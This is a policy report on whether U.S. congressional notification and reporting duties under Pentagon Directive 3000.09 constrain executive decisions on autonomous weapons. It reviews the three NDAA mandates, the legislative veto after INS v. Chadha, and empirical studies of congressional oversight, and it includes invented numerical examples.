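# Do notification and reporting mandates constrain executive policy on military AI autonomy?

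## What must the Pentagon tell Congress about autonomous weapons?

Once a person switches it on, an autonomous weapon can choose and attack a target without further instruction. The main American rules on building and using such weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive is a Pentagon policy rather than a statute. A deputy secretary of defense approved each version, and a later one can approve a replacement without a vote in Congress. Since 2023 Congress has passed three laws about the directive. They require the Secretary of Defense to tell Congress when the policy changes, which weapons officials have approved or rejected, and when someone waives the required review, but they do not limit which weapons the Pentagon may have.

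All three are sections of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law, which Congress names by fiscal year (FY). The FY2024 and FY2026 sections are notification mandates, which are legal duties to tell Congress about a specific decision before or after it takes effect. The FY2025 section is a reporting mandate, a duty to send Congress information on a subject, once or at regular intervals. All the notifications and reports go to the defense committees, meaning the House and Senate committees on armed services and appropriations.

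The question of whether notification and reporting duties restrain an executive predates autonomous weapons. Answering it requires separating three things: whether officials gave notice, whether Congress acted on it, and whether policy changed as a result. A department can meet every deadline without changing its policy. It can also change its policy before sending any notice because it expects a committee to object.

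### Which weapons the directive covers

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that a person watches and can stop still meets the definition if it can attack without further input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find and rank potential targets, time the shot and guide the missile, as long as a person chooses the targets.

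Much then depends on what counts as a specific group. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. A drone built to strike only the six tanks that its operator has marked on a road is semi-autonomous, while a drone built to hunt any tank of that model across a valley is autonomous. The Congressional Research Service, in its *Defense Primer* (2026), explains that these categories rest on the operator's role in choosing targets and engaging them; how sophisticated the technology is has no bearing. (The Service is Congress's own research staff.)

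What the Pentagon must tell Congress depends on how its own staff classify a weapon, but Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what the term "autonomous weapons" means. Officials add to the confusion. One told the news outlet NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive contains no such rule. It requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service points out that this is not the same as manual control, because a commander can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 revision, told reporters from Breaking Defense and other outlets that the policy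 "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, or any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion is probably the most consequential, because software that recommends targets to a headquarters and has no missile attached can plausibly count as something other than a weapon system. CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* for treating the whole kill chain (the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system, and accepts that this would require a new definition.

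### Who signs, and who can skip the signatures

For the remaining weapons, the directive requires a senior review on top of the ordinary process for buying and testing arms. Before a weapon enters formal development, the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before fielding, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment.

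In the first round, reviewers verify that the design leaves room for human judgment and that the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request human input. They also check that the concept accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that a test plan exists, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. By the second round, testing must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and shown that technicians can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The legal review must also be complete.

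Formal development begins only after preliminary design, so research and early prototypes come before any signature. Fielding means operational use, and the directive excludes tests, exercises and experiments. If a service changes an approved weapon, it must get new approvals when the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that the weapon falls outside what the reviewers approved. The Pentagon decides whether a change is that substantial.

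Four classes of weapon need no senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt. Supervised autonomous weapons, such as a shipboard gun that shoots down incoming missiles, are exempt if they defend a manned base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attack and fire at materiel, not people. The same exemption covers supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. Autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel are also exempt. All these weapons still go through the normal acquisition process, and the under secretary for acquisition must ensure that the department's guidance requires staff to document why each one qualifies.

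In cases of "urgent military need", any one of the four reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review requirement. One request and one approval can therefore replace both rounds of review. The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or provide for a later check on whether the need has passed. The waiver removes only the senior approvals and the checks that go with them. The separate rules on testing still apply, and each military service must still obtain a legal review.

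Outsiders have seen almost nothing of how this process works in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of "any particular weapon system" for DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the department as saying little about how it applies the directive.

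### Three duties to inform Congress

Congress began with the one-sentence *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023), which requires the Secretary, within 30 days after modifying the directive, to brief the defense committees on what changed and why. Lawmakers do not seem to have meant this as a constraint. *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps* (Vincent, 2023) quotes the members who reconciled the House and Senate bills. Commenting on a different provision, which they dropped, they wrote that autonomous capabilities would "grow more essential and widespread" and that the department should prepare to govern them.

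A year later, Congress required the Pentagon to report on individual weapons. Officials had been "tight-lipped" about which platforms had gone through review and with what outcome, as DefenseScoop noted in *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments*. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* requires a yearly report listing the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved for use, those that have received a waiver, those still under review, and those that officials did not approve. The report must date each approval and waiver.

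The third law, the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, requires the Secretary to send Congress written notice of each waiver within 30 days after the department issues it. The notice must include the rationale, a description of the weapon or technology, and how long the waiver should last. Congress put this duty into the permanent US Code as *10 USC 130g* (2025), one of two sections with that number. The law also expanded the yearly report, thirteen days before the first edition was due, to list waivers of legal review and weapons that failed such a review.

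| | Section 251 (FY2024) | Section 1066 (FY2025) | Section 1061 (FY2026), 10 U.S.C. 130g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A change to Directive 3000.09 | The calendar | A waiver under the directive or a successor |
| Deadline | 30 days after the change | 31 December 2025, then every year | 30 days after the waiver |
| Recipients | Defense committees | Defense committees | Defense committees |
| Contents | What changed, and the reasons | Lists of weapons approved, waived, under review and not approved | Rationale, description, expected duration |
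| Form | Briefing; no rule on classification | Unclassified report; classified annex optional | Unclassified written notice; classified annex if the Secretary thinks it necessary |
| Penalty for non-compliance | None | None | None |
| Expiry | None | 31 December 2029 | None |

None of the three requires notice before the decision, and none gives Congress a vote. If the Deputy Secretary waives review for a new attack drone on 1 March, the drone can go to a combat unit that day, and a letter that reaches the committees on 31 March is on time. The delay can be much longer for an approval without a waiver, because a weapon approved the day after one yearly report is submitted need not appear until the next. The closest thing to a warning is the list of weapons under review, which can alert a committee to a pending decision only if the review is open when the report is due.

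The wording leaves other gaps. A weapon that Pentagon staff classify as semi-autonomous, or as exempt for one of the other reasons, never enters senior review, so it belongs on none of the four lists. The department's guidance is supposed to make staff record the reasons for the exemption, but no law requires the department to send that record to Congress. This is arguably the largest gap, because a dispute over a weapon's autonomy is most likely to be settled when staff classify it. The phrase "approved … for use" also fits an approval to field a weapon much better than an approval to start developing one. On a narrow reading, a weapon could pass its first review, spend years in development and appear on no list until the second review began.

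Sections 1061 and 1066 both cover any successor to Directive 3000.09. Section 251 does not mention a successor, so if the Pentagon moved its policy into a document with a different number, it could claim, on a literal and rather bold reading, that it owed no briefing. How often the briefing duty applies could also change, because in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the president ordered the directive to be updated and then reviewed every year.

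Congress also left the committees and the department to decide whether to publish the reports. Officials may lawfully release an unclassified report, but nothing in these sections requires anyone to do so. Congress could have required publication. Lawmakers can order an agency to publish its reports in the Federal Register or on its own website, according to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service study.

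The three laws set no consequences for an official who sends a notice late or never sends it. They contain no funding fence, a provision that withholds money until the executive delivers a report or meets a condition. They also don't make the validity of a waiver or policy change depend on telling Congress about it.

### From later notice to approval

Legislatures can attach much heavier duties than these to an executive decision. The range is easiest to see by comparing different legal duties for the same decision, such as a waiver for a particular attack drone.

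Under a later-notice rule such as section 1061, the department sends the committees a letter after the Deputy Secretary approves a waiver. Section 251 works the same way for policy changes. Under a periodic report, the committees see the waiver as one line in a yearly list. The report is due on a known date whether or not anything has happened, so a committee can tell if it is missing, though the older news may make it a weaker check. A committee that receives no letter cannot tell whether the department issued no waiver or failed to send the letter. It is debatable which of the two should rank higher, and section 1066 partly makes up for the weakness of section 1061 by requiring the department to report the waivers again at the end of the year.

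With advance notice, the committees learn of a waiver while officials can still drop it, but the Deputy Secretary may approve it an hour after the notice arrives. A report-and-wait requirement prevents this by making the executive notify Congress and then wait a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, before acting. Lawmakers can use the time to hold a hearing, phone the Secretary or start on a bill.

Certification requires a named official to sign a statement that certain legal conditions are met, such as the drone having passed a particular test, before the waiver can proceed. The official has something to lose by signing falsely. How much this restrains officials depends on the conditions. Certifying that the waiver is "in the national interest" may restrain them less than a long waiting period would. The senior review in Directive 3000.09 is somewhat similar, since three officials must verify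 a list of conditions, but they answer to the Secretary and not to Congress.

Approval is the strictest requirement, because no waiver takes effect until Congress has passed a law permitting it. If Congress does nothing, the drone cannot go ahead, whereas it can under report-and-wait and the other weaker requirements. Congress doesn't act on most things, so this difference usually matters more than the length of any waiting period.

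The three autonomy mandates occupy the two lowest places on this scale.

### Why Congress settles for notice

For half a century Congress had the "legislative veto", which combined notice with a quick vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) traces it to 1932, when President Herbert Hoover offered it in exchange for wide power to reorganise the government. A statute would give the executive some authority but let one or both chambers, or even a single committee, cancel what the executive did with it. The president had no say in the cancellation. By the early 1980s hundreds of statutes contained such a clause.

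The legislative veto ended with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born student with a British passport, had overstayed his visa. In June 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation on grounds of hardship, and the government reported the suspension to Congress, as the law required. Either chamber could then overturn the suspension. In December 1975, three days before that power expired, the House passed a resolution overturning the suspensions for Chadha and five others, without a printed text, debate or recorded vote.

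The Court held that the House had made law without following the Constitution's procedure. The House's vote changed Chadha's legal rights, and an act with that effect must pass both chambers and go to the president. If the president rejects it, two-thirds of each chamber must pass it again. The reasoning applied far beyond immigration. Two weeks later the Court affirmed, without an opinion, a ruling against a veto by both chambers together, which also bypassed the president. Justice Byron White, dissenting, thought the Court's reasoning left Congress with a "Hobson's choice" between writing impossibly detailed laws and giving its power away.

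In Chadha's case, the Court struck down the right to cancel a suspension but kept the duty to report each one. In *Alaska Airlines v. Brock*, it again removed a veto clause and left the rest of the law in place. The Congressional Research Service recounts that lower courts have generally done the same. In those cases, the executive kept the authority Congress had granted, but Congress lost a check that had often been a condition of granting it.

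Reporting duties survived the ruling against the legislative veto because they do not let Congress cancel executive actions. Report-and-wait requirements also survived, and the Congressional Research Service includes them among the mechanisms still open to Congress. The delay is set by the original statute, which both chambers passed and the president signed (or which they passed over a presidential veto). To stop the action, Congress must still pass a new law. Even the administration that had argued against the legislative veto in court was content with reporting provisions. After the ruling, staff recommended reassuring legislators that the executive would comply with existing "report" provisions, according to a White House counsel's file at the Reagan Library.

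Since then, Congress has needed a law to block an executive action, usually a joint resolution of disapproval, which must pass both chambers. The president will normally veto the resolution, because the action came from the president's own administration. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber. If all 100 senators and 435 representatives vote, either 34 senators or 146 representatives can protect the action, even if everyone else in Congress opposes it. If only 90 senators vote, 31 are enough.

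Before *Chadha* in 1983, a president could save an action from a one-house veto only if the resolution failed in both chambers, which at full attendance took half the Senate and a majority of the House. Since then, the president has needed only a little over a third of either chamber.

The arithmetic somewhat overstates the executive's safety. Congress can put a restriction in a bill that the president badly wants to sign, which for defence is usually the "must-pass" NDAA. All three autonomy mandates became law this way. Committees also have leverage that no court can strike down, because they will write next year's budget. *Legislative Vetoes After Chadha* (Congressional Research Service, 2005) found that committee and subcommittee vetoes had survived as part of the accommodations between the two branches, long after Congress stopped relying on one-house and two-house vetoes. Agencies respect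 a committee's objections because they have to come back to the same people for money. But a committee can only apply this pressure to a decision about an autonomous weapon if it knows about the decision, and under present law it may first hear of a waiver 30 days after the Deputy Secretary has granted it.

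## How can a report change policy, and what do studies of oversight find?

If the Deputy Secretary grants a waiver and then notifies four committees by letter, the letter gives the committees no new power, but it can still affect what the Pentagon does. Members of Congress or outside groups may learn of the waiver and fight it. Officials may expect that fight and change the decision before they write the letter. Preparing the letter may also bring lawyers and record-keepers into a decision that a few people would otherwise have made alone. Facts from the letter may end up in a later law.

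The main quantitative studies of congressional oversight count hearings, spending bans, executive orders and uses of force, but not reports. Other researchers have checked whether agencies deliver the reports they owe, which doesn't show whether the reports change anything. The oversight studies are useful here mainly because they suggest how much an official has to fear once Congress knows something.

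### Four routes from a report to a policy change

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways for legislators to find out what agencies are doing. With "police patrols", committees inspect agencies' work themselves to look for trouble. With "fire alarms", they set up procedures that let outsiders, usually interest groups, spot trouble and complain. Patrols take a lot of staff time, so a Congress that mostly waits for alarms may be saving that time rather than giving up on oversight.

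A required report has elements of both police-patrol oversight, in which Congress monitors agencies itself, and fire-alarm oversight, in which outsiders alert Congress to problems. Feinstein (2018), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, suggests that by demanding periodic information Congress arguably outsourced much of the tedious work of monitoring to the executive branch. The officials being monitored therefore write the report, and it may not reach anyone who could raise an alarm. Manufacturers can read a proposed pesticide rule and call their representatives, but when the Deputy Secretary waives review for an attack drone, only the defense committees need to be told. A rival contractor or an arms-control group may never find out.

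Someone in Congress must also respond. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that procedures sometimes work only if individual legislators step in afterwards, and that scholars know far less about legislators' decisions to step in than about the procedures. If a staff member files the letter and no member reads it, the report won't change policy by this route.

Officials can also change a decision because of how they expect Congress to react, which political scientists call anticipated reaction. Section 1061, for example, requires the Pentagon to say how long it expects a waiver to last. An indefinite waiver would be awkward to report, so a Deputy Secretary might grant one for a year instead. The committees would then be notified of a one-year waiver, with no way of knowing that the need to notify them had shortened it.

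The third way a report can change policy is through the department's own offices. Ingber (2019), in *Congressional Administration of Foreign Affairs*, argues that Congress has given up much of its say over the substance of foreign policy but can still influence it with "process controls", measures that change how the executive branch makes decisions. The president usually wins disputes with Congress over foreign affairs, but Ingber points out that the president's position is not fixed in advance and that officials argue among themselves about what it should be. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Congress can affect the outcome by reordering the process and shifting power among those officials.

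A reporting duty can influence the Pentagon's decisions before Congress receives a report. To produce the yearly list under section 1066, staff have to record and date every approval, waiver and rejection, and get the details from the military services. For a waiver notice, they have to write down the reasons, which a lawyer will probably want to read. An official who opposes the waiver can now argue that the Secretary will have to defend it to the committees within a month. Jack Goldsmith, who once headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, argued more broadly in *Power and Constraint* (2012) that after 2001 lawyers, inspectors general, journalists and congressional overseers watched the presidency more closely than critics of its growing power believed.

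This route does not depend on anyone in Congress reading the letter, which makes it attractive where committees are busy or friendly to the department. It is also easy to defeat, because a junior officer can fill in a template after senior officials have decided, in which case the duty produces only a document. Outsiders can rarely tell whether this has happened.

Finally, a report can supply the facts for a later law. *Congressional Power over Executive Branch Policy Making* (MacDonald 2013) describes a small case that shows how specific those facts may need to be. In 1999 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed raising the fees that pesticide makers pay to have safety tests processed, so that industry would cover the cost instead of taxpayers. Congress responded with a limitation rider, a clause in a spending law that forbids an agency to use money for a stated purpose. The rider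 barred the EPA from finishing the fee changes "as proposed at 64 Fed. Reg. 31040, or any similar proposals". Congress kept the ban through fiscal year 2004, and in 2004 it passed a law requiring the agency to adopt Congress's own fee schedule.

Congress could ban the fee increase by citing its page number because the agency had published it. A committee that wanted to cut off money for a particular autonomous weapon would likewise need to know that the weapon existed, roughly what it did and which office was paying for it. The lists and descriptions required by sections 1066 and 1061 could provide some of that information.

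### When does notice change a decision?

An invented example shows how notice and the power to act combine. Suppose a new policy on autonomous weapons is worth 10 points to the executive, but the executive loses 40 points in money, time and embarrassment if Congress defeats it. A duty to notify raises the chance that Congress learns of the policy from 0.2 to 0.9. The executive's expected loss from defeat is that chance, times the chance that Congress acts once it knows, times 40.

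| Chance that Congress acts once it knows | Expected cost without notice | Expected cost with notice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 3.2 | 14.4 |
| 100% | 8 | 36 |

If Congress acts only 5% of the time, notice more than quadruples the executive's expected loss, to 1.8, but the executive keeps the policy because it is worth 10. If Congress acts 40% of the time, notice raises the expected loss from 3.2 to 14.4, and the executive drops the policy. With these numbers, a notification mandate changes the decision once the chance of action passes about 28%. The last row shows that without notice, even a Congress that was certain to act would not deter the executive, because the expected loss would be only 8.

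The executive can also adopt a milder version of the policy instead of dropping it. Suppose the milder version is worth 7, and Congress would act against it 10% of the time, compared with 40% for the full version. Without notice, the full version has a higher net value than the milder one, 6.8 against 6.2. With notice, the full version is worth minus 4.4 and the milder one 3.4, so the executive chooses the milder one. Congress then receives notice of a policy that few members object to, and probably does nothing. An observer who counted hearings and votes would wrongly conclude that the notice had no effect.

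The example makes two simplifications that matter for autonomous weapons. It assumes that the executive notifies Congress early enough for a defeat to harm it. If a drone has done most of its useful work before the notice arrives, the executive already has much of its 10 points, and losing the waiver may subtract well under 40. The example also treats the chance of congressional action as fixed, although a public notice would probably put more pressure on members than a classified one.

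Notice can even make a controversial policy safer for the executive. If committee members heard about a waiver and didn't object, officials can point to their silence when something goes wrong, and those members have a reason to avoid an inquiry. In the example, this would lower the cost of defeat below 40 and might make a cautious official more willing to sign the waiver.

A committee can inflict a defeat by cutting a programme's funding or holding an embarrassing hearing, without a new law that the president could veto. *A signaling theory of congressional oversight*, a formal model of bargaining between committees and agencies, treats a hearing as a signal that takes time and effort to send and that indicates how likely the committee is to pursue a bill overruling the agency. An official who sees a committee spend a day on one waiver may reasonably think such a bill is more likely for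 the next waiver.

### What silence can mean

Suppose the Pentagon sends no waiver notices for two years and the committees hold no hearings about waivers. Officials may have stopped requesting waivers because they did not want to explain them to Congress. It is also possible that the committees stopped paying attention and nobody at the Pentagon worries about what they think. There may have been no urgent military need for a waiver, or officials may have granted waivers without sending the notices.

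When Congress holds few hearings on an agency and rarely sanctions it, outsiders may be unable to tell whether Congress controls the agency or neglects it. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran made this problem famous in a 1983 article on the Federal Trade Commission. They argued that a commission already doing what Congress wanted would give it little reason to hold hearings, whereas many observers had taken the scarcity of hearings and sanctions as a sign that Congress did not control the commission.

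Feinstein sorts the scholars who followed into two camps. Abdication theorists see few hearings and conclude that legislators are shirking, because routine oversight wins few votes and committees tend to be close to the agencies they oversee. Dominance theorists attribute the same pattern to well-designed procedures and watchful interest groups. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, complained that such disagreements often came down to whether scholars assumed that expert officials would systematically mislead legislators or that oversight was enough to stop them.

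The problem also affects how to interpret highly visible oversight. Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014), in *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, note that committees may be most visibly active where Congress has already failed to direct an agency, so a department that faces frequent angry hearings may be the one Congress controls least.

Better evidence exists, though much of it is hard to get. Researchers can look for times when a committee's views change but its visible activity does not. If a critic of autonomous weapons replaces a supporter as chair, and the Pentagon starts approving fewer waivers before any hearing takes place, neglect is a poor explanation for the committee's inactivity. Weingast and Moran did something similar by comparing the Federal Trade Commission's choice of cases with the preferences of the senators who oversaw it. As Clinton and colleagues observe, this works only for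 agencies with measurable outputs, and it requires measuring the preferences of officials and politicians on a common scale. The Pentagon may issue too few waivers for the method to show anything.

Internal records would be more direct evidence that officials adjust policy because they anticipate Congress's reaction. An example would be a draft waiver that someone narrowed, with a note in the margin about what the armed services committees would say. Testimony from officials about why they withdrew a request would also be evidence, though officials have reasons to exaggerate their respect for Congress, particularly when a member of Congress is questioning them.

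A leak can also help explain why committee members said nothing in public about a waiver. If a newspaper reports the waiver and it turns out that members had already questioned it and won a change, they were overseeing it in private. Neglect is the likelier explanation if the notification letter had sat unread in their files for months. A single case of either kind would not show how the committees usually behave.

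### Do hearings change what agencies do?

Feinstein's study comes closest to testing whether attention from Congress changes an agency's conduct. He assembled 14,431 complaints about agencies from 1991 to 2012 that could plausibly have led to a hearing, which he called "infractions". About 80% came from reports by inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies. The rest came from lists of management problems kept by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, and from editorials in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. He checked whether a House committee or subcommittee held a hearing on each complaint within a year, and whether a complaint about the same agency and subject appeared again in the year after that.

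Feinstein matched each infraction that led to a hearing with a similar one that did not, because committees may choose infractions that are unusually easy or hard to fix, which would skew a simple comparison. Both infractions in a pair had to concern the same type of subject and fall within the same two-year Congress. He matched them as closely as possible on nine other traits, including press attention, the politics of the agency and committee, and whether the agency worked on defense or foreign affairs.

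Problems came back 40.9% of the time without a hearing and 33.3% of the time with one, a relative reduction of 18.5%. Feinstein estimates that hearings prevent about 47 repeat infractions a year. The estimated effect was about as large when one party controlled both branches as when the parties shared control.

In one of his cases, the effect was uneven. After failures of Firestone tires killed more than a hundred people, Congress in 2000 ordered the federal road-safety agency to build a system for collecting accident claims from manufacturers. The agency was slow to act. A House subcommittee criticised it at a hearing in February 2002, and the first phase was ready nine months later. At the same hearing, members also criticised the agency for its late rule on tire-pressure warnings. The agency then issued a rule so weak that a court struck it down, and more than two and a half years after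 the hearing it still had no valid replacement.

The study has several weaknesses as evidence about weapons policy. Matching cannot remove differences that Feinstein did not measure, and he acknowledges that infractions vary in their importance to donors, interest groups and individual legislators. He measures outcomes by whether a problem is mentioned again in one of his sources, so an agency that hid a problem better would count as improved. The sample leans heavily towards matters such as procurement and staffing, where few people defend the failure. Disputes over how much autonomy a weapon should have are more like the politically contested infractions, for which the estimated reduction was 14.6% and the margin of error included zero.

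The study also provides little direct evidence about notices. It measures what happens after a committee has learned of a problem and decided to hold a public hearing on it, and most reports never lead to one. In recent Congresses, House committees held a median of 221 critical hearings a year and Senate committees 82, for the entire federal government. But Feinstein counts only hearings that took place, so his figure understates the effect of oversight if officials also fix problems because they fear a hearing.

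Feinstein's findings on when committees hold hearings are perhaps more relevant to the autonomy mandates. He found that oversight became less likely as the views of the committee and the full chamber diverged. A committee can call a hearing, but only the full Congress can pass a law to punish the agency. A committee that disagrees with the chamber may therefore prefer not to hold a hearing, since it could alert colleagues who would then write a law the committee dislikes. If the defense committees favor autonomous weapons more than Congress as a whole does, this logic suggests that they will keep some notices to themselves even when a majority of Congress would want to know about them.

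Congress may also pay less attention to reports than it once did. In a 2023 study of hearing transcripts, MacDonald found that oversight by the House Energy and Commerce Committee declined substantially, starting in the late 1980s. The committee still held hearings, but increasingly used them to discuss general policy rather than what officials were doing. The finding covers only one committee, which does not oversee the Pentagon.

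### Committees, spending bans and staff

Sending a report to more committees may not make up for one that is inattentive. Feinstein favours overlapping jurisdictions, roughly because one committee may hold the hearing that another avoids, but Clinton and colleagues give reason to doubt that this helps. In 2007 and 2008 they tried to survey every federal executive who ran or managed a programme, and 2,225 of the 6,690 replied, from 128 agencies. The executives rated how much influence the White House and congressional committees had over policy in their agency, and estimated how many committees actively oversaw it.

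The more congressional committees oversaw an agency, the more influence its executives attributed to the White House relative to Congress. Moving from one or two committees to three or four raised the president's perceived advantage by 0.22 on a scale from minus 4 to plus 4, nearly a third of a standard deviation. Among executives within the same agency, the difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation. Executives in the more political parts of the Pentagon, such as the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Missile Defense Agency, reported an average of seven to eight committees, compared with three to four in less political parts such as the Defense Logistics Agency.

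A survey can detect influence that leaves no public trace, including anticipated reaction, because officials know whom they worry about. But the answers are perceptions, two-thirds of those approached did not reply, and the survey covers a single Congress in which Democrats faced a Republican president near the end of his second term. The authors suspect that many committees find it hard to agree or to coordinate, but their data could not properly separate the two explanations. They also stress that the results don't show that Congress is ineffectual.

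Both studies may be right, because they measure different things. In the invented example, adding a recipient raises the chance that someone in Congress learns of a policy, but may lower the chance that Congress can agree on a response.

*Limitation Riders and Congressional Influence over Bureaucratic Policy Decisions* (MacDonald 2010) examines Congress's use of riders like the one that stopped the pesticide fees. It covers riders in House spending bills from 1993 to 2002 and every rider forbidding a regulatory action from 1989 to 2009. Congress used more riders when its majorities disagreed with the president. Like the autonomy mandates, riders are part of bills that presidents are reluctant to veto, but they expire with the year's funding unless Congress renews them. Of the 105 separate bans on regulations in MacDonald's later article, half lasted two years or less, but a few lasted decades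 and raised the average to almost five years.

MacDonald argues that agencies often give way to the mere threat of a rider. That is plausible, but counts of riders are weak evidence for it because they leave out the threats that worked. They include only cases where an agency did not back down in time or Congress did not trust it to. The setting also differs from weapons policy. Agencies usually have to publish a proposed regulation and invite comments before adopting it, so Congress already had the information, and riders gave it the power to act. The defense committees already have the spending power but too little information about autonomous weapons, which is the better argument for the notification mandates.

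Congress needs staff to use the information it receives. Bolton and Thrower (2015), in *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism*, tested whether presidents act alone less often when Congress has the staff and expertise to resist. House and Senate committees together employed slightly more than 300 people in 1914 and over 3,000 by the 2010s. Until 1946, Congress typically borrowed expert staff from the departments it oversaw. It also gained its own research and audit agencies during the same century. Bolton and Thrower treat the mid-1940s as the point when Congress went from weak to capable.

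A study of executive orders (the president's formal written instructions to the government) from 1905 to 2013, summarised for LSE (2015), found that before 1945 presidents issued 55% more orders a year when the opposing party controlled Congress. Afterwards, they issued 10% fewer when they and Congress disagreed. Barber, Bolton and Thrower (2019) argue similarly in *Legislative Constraints on Executive Unilateralism in Separation of Powers Systems* that restraint depends on whether an opposed legislature can retaliate, and that executives are less constrained when parties are polarised and majorities are thin. Thrower explains in Vanderbilt University's *When legislatures can and can't check executive powers* (2019) that the same reasoning applies to state governors.

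The new committee staff in the earlier study arrived at about the same time as the Second World War, the Cold War and a vastly larger federal government, any of which could have changed how presidents used executive orders. Bolton and Thrower partly address this problem by showing that the pattern also follows congressional staff numbers and spending over time. But executive orders are public, and Congress can read them on the day they appear in the Federal Register, so the study shows only what a capable Congress can do about decisions it can see.

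In *Investigating the President* (2016), Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler compared the time committees spent investigating with presidents' approval ratings, and found that heavy investigation tended to lower approval. That gives presidents a reason to avoid investigations even when Congress cannot pass a law. But lower approval does not necessarily change policy, and a notice about one weapon is unlikely to produce months of televised hearings. Starting an investigation also takes more than facts. In *Keeping tabs on the executive*, Selin and Moore (2023) summarise earlier research as finding that institutional, individual, policy and partisan incentives drive investigations.

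William Howell and Jon Pevehouse's *While Dangers Gather* (2007) comes closest to military affairs. They found that presidents were less likely to use major military force when their own party was weaker in Congress, which suggests that presidents anticipate opposition even on questions of war. Such comparisons are hard to make fairly because presidents face different crises. Feinstein calls the wider evidence mixed on whether Congress defers to the executive in foreign affairs.

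| Work | What it counts | What it relates that to |
|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | House oversight hearings | Whether the same problem returns |
| Clinton and colleagues | Committees overseeing an agency | Officials' ratings of political influence |
| MacDonald | Spending riders | Disagreement between Congress and the president |
| Bolton and Thrower | Executive orders | Party control and congressional capacity |
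| Kriner and Schickler | Investigations | Presidential approval |
| Howell and Pevehouse | Uses of military force | The president's party strength in Congress |

### Moving a decision out of sight

Another explanation for the drop in executive orders after 1945 is that presidents can often achieve the same result with a different document, as Kaufman and Rogowski point out in *Divided Government, Strategic Substitution, and Presidential Unilateralism* (2023). The law requires presidents to publish executive orders and proclamations in the Federal Register, but not memoranda. Memoranda also get less press coverage, and few members of Congress pay attention to them.

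Kaufman and Rogowski gathered 33,921 presidential directives of many kinds, issued between 1946 and 2020. Under divided government, presidents were more likely to choose memoranda and other less visible forms over executive orders and proclamations. They issued more directives in total under divided government than under unified government, so the apparent restraint in the executive-order figures was at least partly a switch to other types of directive.

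Of these studies, this one comes closest to examining notification duties, although it compares periods of party control and does not isolate the effect of a particular reporting rule. It quotes an earlier remark by Howell that presidents can avoid the reporting requirements on executive orders by issuing their policies as memoranda or other directives. Pentagon staff have a similar opportunity when they decide whether a weapon is autonomous, because a weapon labeled semi-autonomous is exempt from the review and therefore from any waiver notice.

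Suppose the executive in the invented example can also relabel the policy, which loses it 2 points in inconvenience but keeps Congress's chance of learning about the policy at 0.2. Congress would still act 40% of the time if it found out. The full policy is then worth 4.8 to the executive after the expected loss from defeat, compared with 3.4 for the milder version it would otherwise have adopted, so the executive relabels. The committees receive no notice, and if they judge the duty by how few waivers they see, they may well conclude that it is working.

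## Does the executive deliver the reports it owes?

In the invented example, a duty to notify raised the chance that Congress learned of a policy from 0.2 to 0.9. That assumes officials nearly always send the notices they owe. It is hard to tell how often the Pentagon sends its notices, because no one keeps a complete list of those it owes. The best evidence comes from a different duty, under which the State Department must send Congress the international agreements that presidents make without the Senate's consent. Three law professors sued for the records and found that officials had reported many agreements late and had apparently never reported a thousand or more.

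### How many reports does Congress ask for?

Congress placed 1,429 new reporting requirements on the Pentagon in fiscal year 2020, up from 513 in fiscal year 2000, according to the department's own counts, published in the Government Accountability Office's *Defense Management* (2022). Each new requirement counts once, whether it calls for a single report, a yearly report or a notice due only if a particular event occurs. The total includes briefings, as well as requests that appear only in the committee reports accompanying a bill, which do not have the force of law.

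The figure of 1,429 for 2020 counts new reporting requirements, not the reports the Pentagon had to write that year, although Fortune (2026) gave nearly the same figures as the number of mandated reports. The count excludes a yearly report that Congress first required in 2015, even though it was still due in 2020, and includes a notice that nobody had to write because the event that would have triggered it never happened.

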